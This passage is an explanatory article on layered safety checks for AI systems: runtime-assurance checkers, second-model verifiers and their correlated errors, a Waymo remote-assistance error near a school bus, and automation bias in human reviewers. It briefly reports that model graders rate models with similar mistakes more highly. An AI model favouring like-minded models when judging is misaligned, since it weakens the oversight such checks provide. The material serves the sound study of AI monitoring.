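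AI could weaken the separation between sensors. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to combine data from different sensors in US warning systems to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster, with humans keeping the final decision on nuclear use. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that Chinese interest in such fusion may undermine the use of dual phenomenology. If one model turns infrared and radar data into a single probability of attack, an error in that model affects both sources, much as NORAD's computer did. Fusion may well be more accurate on average, but to check one sensor against the other, officers would still need to see each sensor's data without it passing through the model.

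### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down by adjusting the trim of its tail. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that false data from a single sensor made MCAS force a Lion Air plane and an Ethiopian Airlines plane into repeated dives. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Levin's (2020) *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* covers the vulnerability created by relying on one sensor in part of its chapter on MCAS.

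The plane had a second angle-of-attack sensor on the other side of its nose, and its reading was evidence against the false one. A disagreement between two sensors isn't enough to identify the faulty one, but MCAS could stay off when they disagreed because the pilots could fly the plane by hand. A two-out-of-two vote, which requires both sensors to agree before the system acts, suits a function that can be left off. A function that must keep running needs a third channel to break the tie.

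Boeing had relied on the pilots to step in if the system malfunctioned. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found Boeing wrongly assumed they could overcome a malfunction, although most of them barely knew the system existed. The pilots had to work out what was happening while the software kept pushing the plane's nose down.

Before the plane returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required MCAS to read both sensors, as World of Aviation reports. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle became too high, and capped its force so that pilots could always pull the nose back up. Comparing the sensors makes a wrong activation less likely, and the cap limits the harm if one happens, even if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

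### A simple checker for a complex controller

Engineers can put the same kind of cap around software that is too complicated to verify. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design for this, called Simplex, in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the system, and a small piece of decision logic compares each of its commands with safe limits. If a command would exceed them, the logic switches to a simple controller that engineers have tested thoroughly. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which backed up its new flight control software with control laws from the older 747.

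Engineers working on driverless cars often call the complex part the doer and the simple part the checker. In aviation, the usual term for this arrangement is runtime assurance. The standards body ASTM International has published a standard practice for it, F3269, which covers aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the ordinary way. In each version, a different team should build the checker, with its own code and preferably its own sensors, because a checker that shares the doer's code can share its bugs.

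The checker must step in while the fallback can still work. Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second toward a stationary object. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 6 meters per second every second. The distance it needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 43.3 meters.

If the checker runs ten times a second, the car moves 2 meters between checks. At a gap of 45 meters, the checker must reject a command to keep going, because only 43 meters would remain at the next check. Engineers use the term "recoverable region" for the set of situations from which the fallback can still succeed, and the checker's job is to keep the system inside it.

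At the plant, the checker could guard against the kind of pressure rise that preceded the Bellingham rupture. Suppose the pipe can withstand 100 bar, a closed valve raises the pressure by 2 bar a second, and a relief system needs 15 seconds to start. Closing the valve could add 30 bar, so the checker allows it only when the pressure is below 70 bar. Above that, it slows the pumps first. The rule doesn't depend on infrared images, and engineers can test it at every pressure the plant is likely to reach.

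This design can guarantee that the system stays within its limits whatever the complex controller proposes, even if the model is faulty or hacked. The guarantee depends on four conditions: the checker's measurements are accurate to within a known error, it correctly calculates what happens next, the fallback works, and no command can bypass the checker. The main argument for the design is that these conditions are far easier to establish than the correctness of a large neural network.

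The driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described it at the CES trade show in January 2026, resembles Simplex. A large model trained to drive from camera data runs alongside an older, conventional driving system. A separate evaluator decides whether the model can handle the situation safely and, if not, hands over to the conventional system. But a judgment about how well a model can handle a scene is a weaker safeguard than a calculation of braking distance, because models can be confident and wrong. If both systems rely on the same cameras, glare could also mislead both.

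### Where fixed limits fail

A checker can make the wrong decision if its own measurements are wrong. If the car's radar doesn't detect the stationary object, the checker calculates that the road is clear and approves full speed. The plant's checker would have a similar problem if it relied on the camera model's report, because it would apply a correct rule to false data whenever the report was wrong. Its pressure gauge should be separate from the systems it checks, and it may need three gauges, with a vote among their readings.

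Limits that are too tight cause needless stops. A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejected one in a thousand, and each error caused a separate stop, the car would stop 36 times an hour. To keep needless stops to one in 100 hours, the checker could make no more than one such error in 3.6 million decisions. Stopping can be dangerous, and passengers and plant operators tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. Designers can loosen the limits, but this reduces the margin that protects against bad measurements and slow brakes.

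Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment, so that pilots who fly low on purpose rarely notice it. It can wait this long because the danger is easy to calculate from the plane's path and a stored map of the terrain.

Many hazards have no such formula. A checker can cap the dose that a medical device delivers, but a dose limit can't reveal that the scan belongs to another patient. It can stop a security system from sending armed police based on one camera, but it can't determine whether the object in the picture is a gun. At pump 4, steam mistaken for leaking gas could lead to a valve closure that respects every pressure limit but cuts off customers needlessly. The pressure rule keeps the pipe from bursting but can't establish whether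 gas is leaking. Where no gas sensor is close enough to check, a person or a system has to interpret the picture again.

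## Checks by a second model or a second provider

If no gas sensor is close enough to pump 4, the plant can send the camera's picture to a second vision-language model, perhaps one from another company. The second model can stop a false alert only if it correctly reads a picture that the first model misread. How often that happens depends on the second model's accuracy and on how often both models misread the same pictures.

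### How often both models are wrong

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two models and r the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated. If r is 1, both models fail on exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. With two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives these results:

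| Correlation r | Both wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

At r = 0.5, the models are both wrong about ten times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

The last column matters most for a gate, because the second model checks only the pictures that the first has flagged. Suppose each model raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless pictures. If their errors were independent, the second would confirm about 1 of the week's 100 false alerts. If their errors were correlated at r = 0.5, it would confirm about 50. An engineer could not detect this difference by testing the second model alone, because its false-alarm rate would be 1% in both cases.

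Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, however correlated their errors are. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in at most 5% if their errors are correlated. A very accurate second model therefore keeps shared errors rare even if it resembles the first.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If n votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

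(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. (A family is a group of related models, usually from one developer.) The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

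9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 votes.

Five such models count as about 2.0 votes, and adding more could never bring the total to 2.6, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows.

The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces random variation. It doesn't show whether a panel is better than its best member, because several weaker models that share a mistake can outvote that member.

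### Evidence from pictures

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 open-weight vision-language models from eight families on three large sets of questions about pictures. On the main set, the correlation between models' errors averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Depending on the set, the 17 models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. Bugaud calculated this from the pattern of correlations among all the models, whereas the simpler formula above would give fewer than two voters on the main set.

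The best model was right but outvoted on 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, so a mistake they all shared had at least five votes. Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy on the outvoted questions by 18 to 26 percentage points, but gave weak families more influence.

Voting also corrected some of the best model's mistakes, so the two effects nearly canceled out. On the main set, a vote weighted by each model's accuracy was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best model alone. A perfect judge that chose the best available answer to each question would have reached 95.1%, so at least one model was sometimes right when the vote was wrong.

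Zhang's blurring test showed that models can ignore the relevant part of a picture. Zhang also found 11 questions on which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer. The sample is tiny, but it shows that models from different sources can agree because they make the same guess about what such pictures usually contain.

Tekin, Xu and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results in *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*. They found low error correlations between models with different architectures on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, and their system beat the best single model on that set by 8.09%. The researchers selected models that had failed on different questions, then trained a small network to combine the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, rather than just counting votes. The network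 could sometimes find the right answer when most of the models were wrong. Several teams of two to four models did better than all six together. A plant could copy this method only if it had many pictures with known answers to train on.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to testing a gate. The researchers gave models 260 screenshots, each with an instruction to click on something. GPT-6.1 clicked in the wrong place 23 times. The researchers then got a second click for each screenshot, either by calling GPT-6.1 again or by asking Gemini 3.8, a cheaper model from another company. If the two clicks were too far apart, the system held the action back.

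| | Second call to GPT-6.1 | Call to Gemini 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks held back | 11 | 37 |
| Wrong clicks among them | 4 | 14 |
| Correct clicks among them | 7 | 23 |
| Wrong clicks that went ahead | 19 | 9 |

The other model caught 61% of the errors and the repeat call caught 17%, but the other model also held back more than three times as many clicks. About the same share of the held clicks were wrong in both cases (38% and 36%). For a fairer comparison, Shi and colleagues adjusted the limits so that both methods allowed 93.1% of clicks. The other model then caught 9 of the 23 errors and the repeat call caught 6. The other model's advantage is plausible, but with so few errors it could be due to chance.

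Screen clicks also differ from physical scenes. A screenshot is sharp, has no steam, glare or darkness, and shows the target with exact edges. Shi and colleagues included some harder material, such as photographs of crowded shop shelves and aerial images. When GPT-6.1 missed an object in these images in all three of its calls, one call to another model found it only 0.7% to 9% of the time. A second model would be a poor way to find the leaks that the plant's first model misses.

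In 32 of 36 comparisons on photographs, documents and screens, a different model was better than a repeat call to the same model at confirming real objects while rejecting false ones, which is what a gate needs to do.

### Programs that fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separate developers make independent errors. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every version on the same million test cases.

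Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Using programs from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since the ones the researchers analyzed first all involved programs from both.

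*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, using models from several companies, wrote the 48 programs that passed an initial test, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs used the wrong circle in a geometric calculation, and this mistake appeared in different languages and with models from different companies.

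Voting still helped, as a single program failed on 387 tests on average and a majority vote of three failed on 131. The vote mostly removed failures peculiar to one bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Adding programs that share the same mistake would not remove the remaining failures. Knight and Leveson similarly concluded from their own results that several versions may be useful but are less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts.

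### Evidence from text

Language models also tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

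*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Models grading answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the graded models' accuracy. A plant that chooses the verifier that agrees most with its first model may therefore be selecting for shared mistakes.

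Part of the trend may come from the test questions. Once models answer the easy questions correctly, most of their remaining errors are on hard questions and questions with a wrong answer key, where two good models can both appear to fail. But a gate also has to handle hard cases, and if the difficulty lies in the picture, switching to another company's model does not remove it.

A panel of models can be no more accurate than its best member. Kohli had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two related sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed on the first set, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine models with the same individual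 accuracy but independent errors would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

These sentences were often ambiguous even to people. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on a clearer task at Amazon, checking whether a product description supported a stated fact, such as a laptop stand being silver. The study used a panel of seven models with three prompts each. The 21 combinations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but no single combination did better than the panel. An expert reviewed 100 cases in which all 21 agreed and overturned none, though with a sample this small the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

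Scarinci and colleagues also compared two ways of building a panel of three. Three model families with one prompt were right 91.8% of the time, slightly more often than one family with three prompts (89.9%).

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written and which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 64 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

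GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, so this result is not clear evidence for using a second provider. On the 29 pieces that allowed a full comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from a third company, scored no better than a fresh review by Claude. The mixed pair also missed 65 of the 150 planted errors. A program determined which errors each reviewer had found, and nobody checked the results by hand.

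### Accuracy or a different maker

Gorbett and colleagues studied whether two models share fewer errors when they come from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements. They trained two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity rather than its written answers.

| | Same family | Different families |
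|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Both accept a false statement, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Both accept a false statement, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Changing the model family reduced the correlation both times, but it barely changed how often both models accepted a false statement. With the second probe, that rate rose slightly.

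This follows from the joint-error formula. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements. Lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and halving both error rates reduces them to 4.2%. When models are often wrong, much of the overlap is due to chance, and using a model from a different maker doesn't reduce that part.

The same reduction in r has a larger effect when the models are more accurate. If both error rates are 1%, the chance term is only 0.01%, so shared errors are roughly r times 1%, and the reduction removes 27% of them. Gorbett and colleagues' result is therefore a weaker argument against a second provider when both models are very good, as long as the second model has a lower correlation with the first.

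A model that differs more from the first can still be a worse verifier if it is less accurate. Suppose the first model is wrong 5% of the time. If a second model from the same company is also wrong 5% of the time, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong in 2.6% of cases. If the second model instead comes from another company, the correlation might fall to 0.3, but if that model is wrong 15% of the time, both are wrong in 3.1% of cases.

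This largely reconciles the studies. In most of them, a different model repeats fewer of the first model's errors than a second call to the same model or a closely related model does. They disagree mainly on how much a different model helps, and some of the largest gains have other explanations. GPT-5.4 may have been a stronger reviewer than Claude in Song's test, and Gemini 3.8 held back far more clicks in the test by Shi and colleagues. Gorbett and colleagues report averages over many pairs of models, but shared false acceptance in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A particular pair can work very well or be useless, and knowing which companies made the models does little to predict which.

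The disagreement is not fully settled. Probes may behave differently from written answers, and judging a short statement is different from judging an infrared picture. None of these studies tested two accurate models on live camera alerts, so a plant has to test its own pair of models.

### When a second provider is worth using

The cost formula for checks can be turned into a rule for choosing between two verifiers. Suppose the plant already uses a second call to its own model, which confirms a share s₁ of real leaks and f₁ of false alerts. Another provider's model confirms s₂ and f₂, and using it adds a cost of k for money and delay. As before, p is the probability that the alert is real, A is the loss from a needless action and M is the loss from a missed leak. Changing to the other provider is worthwhile when

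(1 − p)(f₁ − f₂)A > p(s₁ − s₂)M + k.

The left side is the benefit of stopping more false alerts, and the right side is the harm from rejecting more real leaks plus the extra cost.

Suppose the repeat call confirms 98% of real leaks and 80% of false alerts, while the second provider's model confirms 93% and 50%. For the plant's typical alert, with p at about 8%, A at 1 and M at 20, the benefit from confirming fewer false alerts is 0.28 units and the harm from missing more leaks is 0.08. The second provider is worth using if k is below about 0.19. If a missed leak counted as 100 units instead of 20, the harm would rise to 0.41 and the plant should keep the repeat call.

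The benefit grows with the harm that a wrong action would do. For a shutdown of the whole site, with A at 50, it is almost 14 units per alert. But a verifier that confirms half of all false alerts is still far too unreliable to authorize that shutdown on its own, because the average loss would be about 23 units, compared with 1.65 for ignoring the alert. For such an action, a second provider can be one of several checks, but it should not replace a separate measurement.

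The plant also needs time to wait for the answer and a verifier about as capable as the first model. A weaker verifier may be acceptable if holding an action does little harm, as with a click, but holding a valve closure may let gas escape. Gemini 3.8 missed 27.3% of the click targets when it worked alone, compared with 8.9% for GPT-6.1. Its disagreements with GPT-6.1 still exposed many of GPT-6.1's errors, but they also caused 23 correct clicks to be held back.

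Finally, the two models must rarely make the same errors on the plant's own pictures. The engineers can test this by running the second model on recorded alerts whose causes they know, without letting it control anything. If it confirms 40 of 100 false alerts, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to tell a useful verifier from a nearly useless one. Estimating how many real leaks it rejects takes longer because real leaks are rarer.

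Even if the engineers don't know what causes the models' shared errors, they can find some by asking both models about opposite statements. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models both do so, they share an error. At the plant, the two statements could be "gas is escaping from pump 4" and "no gas is escaping from pump 4". For the models' direct answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't expose the rest, because models that accept the same false statement and reject its true opposite don't contradict themselves.

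In several situations, another provider's model is the wrong tool:

| Situation | Problem with a second provider | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The available second model is much weaker | It repeats some errors and adds its own | A stronger model, or a new call to the first one |
| The picture is blurred or something blocks the view | Both models receive the same bad picture | A gas sensor or another camera |
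| The action is due within a second or two | The answer may arrive too late | A fixed rule that runs on site |
| The pictures show patients, workers or secret equipment | Another company receives them | A second model on the plant's own computers |
| Both models depend on the same network or data center | One outage removes both | A safe fallback that needs no connection |

The last problem is a common-cause failure. Two providers may rent computers from the same cloud company, and the plant may connect to both through one cable. The providers may also sell closely related models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Buyers should ask which model a product uses and where it runs, then compare its errors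 with those of the model they already have.

### How to arrange the check

The second model should not see the first model's verdict. The verdict adds no new evidence about the leak, but it can lead the second model toward the same answer, which raises r. For example, the prompt "Another system found a leak at pump 4 with 87% confidence. Is that right?" suggests an answer to the second model.

The direct evidence for blind checking by models is suggestive but limited. When Shi and colleagues had models review their own drafts of what was on a screen, the models confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate, so the review brought no overall gain. Two of three models did improve on counting objects in photographs. Song reports that in an earlier pilot, reviewers that could see previous conclusions only confirmed them. But in the main data, Claude did not do significantly better in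 a fresh session than in the conversation where it had written the material. Blind checking is sensible mainly because it takes few resources and hiding the verdict removes one known way for errors to spread.

The software should give the second model all the useful facts and leave out only the first model's conclusion, confidence and explanation. If pump 4 vents steam every morning, for example, both models should receive the venting schedule, because it is evidence about the pump. An explanation can also make a verifier more likely to reject correct reports, as it did with some models in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

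The verifier should also receive the original images. If the first system cuts out a moving shape and sends only that, the second model can't detect the vent beside it or the shaking of the camera. Several frames from before and after the alert would be better still, and a view from another camera would add new evidence.

A second check can catch more errors when it uses a closer crop of the same picture. Shi and colleagues compared two clicks from GPT-6.1, each refined on an enlarged part of the screen. Disagreement between them caught 50% of the model's remaining errors, up from 17% without the enlargement. When the second click came from Gemini 3.8, also zoomed in, disagreement caught 70%. But closer crops can also remove context. In another test, the researchers used four crops to confirm the objects that a model had reported in a whole image. This reduced errors by 20% to 46% in four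 cases but increased them by 13% and 38% in two others, where the crops often failed to confirm objects that were really there.

The software should ask both models for specific details, such as where the plume begins and which way it moves. Two models that have misread the picture may then point to different places, which would reveal the mistake. If they answer only yes or no, two wrong answers always match. In the click test, a second call to GPT-6.1 landed on the same wrong point in 83% of its errors, while Gemini 3.8 did so in only 39%.

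The models should report what they see, and ordinary software should compare the reports. Shi and colleagues found that models summarize their own observations badly. In one response about a picture with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed every shape correctly and then gave totals that added up to 188. Across 50 such pictures, it wrote a perfect list 20 times, but its totals were wrong in 19 of those. At the plant, each model could return the location of the plume, its direction and any nearby source of steam. The software would then use a fixed rule to check whether the two reports match.

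Designers must decide in advance what happens when the models disagree. When the panel contradicted the original label, as it did in 11% of cases, Scarinci and colleagues sent the case to an expert. They accepted the rest automatically. *Indoor Scene Intelligence from Geometric-Semantic Hierarchy Transfer* describes a similar arrangement, in which two different vision systems look for safety equipment in the same pictures of buildings, and cases where they disagree are flagged for human review. One of the systems also rejects doubtful detections, but the developers did not check which rejections were correct, so nobody knows how much real equipment it discarded.

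A third model could break the tie, but it adds little information if it resembles the others. At a correlation of r = 0.5, two models are worth 1.33 independent votes and three are worth 1.5. Having a model examine the competing answers may work better than counting them. On 600 further screenshots, a simple vote among three models missed 12.3% of the targets. Having a model score the candidate clicks, and compare them in the picture if the models disagreed, reduced this to 9.3%. This method took more than nine model calls per screenshot, so a plant could use it only when there is time.

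For pump 4, when the first model reports a leak, the software could send the original frames and the vent schedule to the second provider without the report. The valve would close if both models place the plume at the same flange within ten seconds and the pressure is within its limit. If the models disagree or no answer arrives in time, the plant would slow the pumps, sound a local alarm and call an operator, who would receive the frames and both reports.

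## The human reviewer

When the two models disagree about pump 4, the software calls an operator. The quality of the review depends partly on the designers of the operator's screen, who choose which pictures and questions it shows, how long the operator has to answer and which answers are possible.

A simple version shows one enlarged picture with a red box around the smudge and the text "Leak at pump 4, confidence 87%". Two buttons, "Confirm" and "Reject", are below the picture, along with a clock that counts down from sixty seconds. If the clock reaches zero, the valve stays open. The operator cannot see what happened before the alert or answer that the picture is too blurred to judge.

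Companies that already provide human review have made various choices. VOLT and Omnilert both look for threats on school cameras. Education Week (2025) reports that VOLT's reviewers watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment, and that its chief executive wants them to be able to make a "split-second decision". Omnilert's notifications can include video and enlarged pictures of the suspected weapon, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

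Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a vehicle without steering it. The car sends a question, such as which lane a row of traffic cones closes, and a remote agent answers it. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind recordings, and see a 3D view of what the software has detected.

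### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has no divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed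 the bus, including the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

The car's first response was correct, and the check led it to a wrong one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents' answers as advice that the car's system can use or reject. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies the office questioned assured it that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt these assurances. A car can reject an answer that conflicts with its own measurements, such as advice to drive into an object it has detected. But if it asks about a bus because it cannot interpret the signals, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

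Waymo had already recalled its software over a different problem with school buses. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That December, Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo had updated between November 5 and 17.

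The Austin case occurred about eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. The recall report does not mention remote agents, and correcting how the car responds to blocking a bus would not prevent a person from giving the car a wrong answer.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Austin's school district had counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company declined. Waymo said it believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, cites a rough estimate that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

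In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

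Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This may reflect a real improvement, but a citation requires a record of the violation. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

The sequence of events on January 12 is fairly clear, although the NTSB calls its account preliminary. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also unclear whether the car would have driven on if the agent had not answered "No", and why the agent gave that answer. The agent might have had a poor view, misread the question or simply made a mistake. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

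### Automation bias

The question from the Austin car did not suggest an answer, but most review screens show the machine's verdict. Seeing the verdict can cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

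| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. The AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases. Radiologists who used an AI this inaccurate every day might learn to distrust it.

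AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study that tracked readers' eyes. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, and readers spent less time looking at these cases. A reviewer who has barely looked at part of an image cannot correct the AI's mistake there, so telling reviewers to think harder about the verdict may not help much.

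Experience made a larger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that false AI marks don't affect experts. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

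People also make the opposite error of rejecting information because it comes from a machine, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, calls "algorithmic aversion". But in the MASAI trial, radiologists often overruled the AI, and this helped to keep false alarms down. A plant therefore needs to know both how often its operators reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior doctors tend to gain the most from correct alerts and lose the most from wrong ones, so removing the AI's suggestions could also harm the people they mislead most.

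### How a number on the screen misleads

The displayed confidence can cause a related problem called anchoring, in which a judgment stays too close to the first figure a person sees. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows how much this can matter:

odds after looking = odds before looking × (chance of this picture with a leak / chance of this picture without one).

In the plant example, the operator should leave the valve open only if the probability of a leak is below 4.8%, or odds of 1 to 20. The typical alert starts at odds of 9 to 100, so the operator should reject it if the picture is at least 1.8 times as likely without a leak as with one. A visible steam vent behind the plume could easily provide that much evidence.

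An operator who starts from the displayed 87% would reject the alert only if the picture were 134 times as likely without a leak as with one. The vent might then look like a minor detail. The operator would also count some of the evidence twice, since the model calculated its 87% from the same picture.

### When real hazards are rare

An operator can also miss a leak because real leaks are rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a clock face and report its occasional double steps. Within half an hour, they were missing more of these.

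Rarity can cause people to miss targets even without long hours of watching. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The volunteers stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

A gate reduces this problem because real hazards make up a larger share of what people review. Someone who watched every camera reading at the plant would see a leak in one of every 1,000 readings, while someone who reviewed only alerts would see a leak in about one of every 12. But at a site with many false alarms and almost no leaks, an operator might correctly reject 200 alerts in a row and then reject a real one out of habit.

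The mix of cases can also affect how people judge them. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a mammogram if AI sorting gives some lists more cancers than usual.

### A clarinet in Florida

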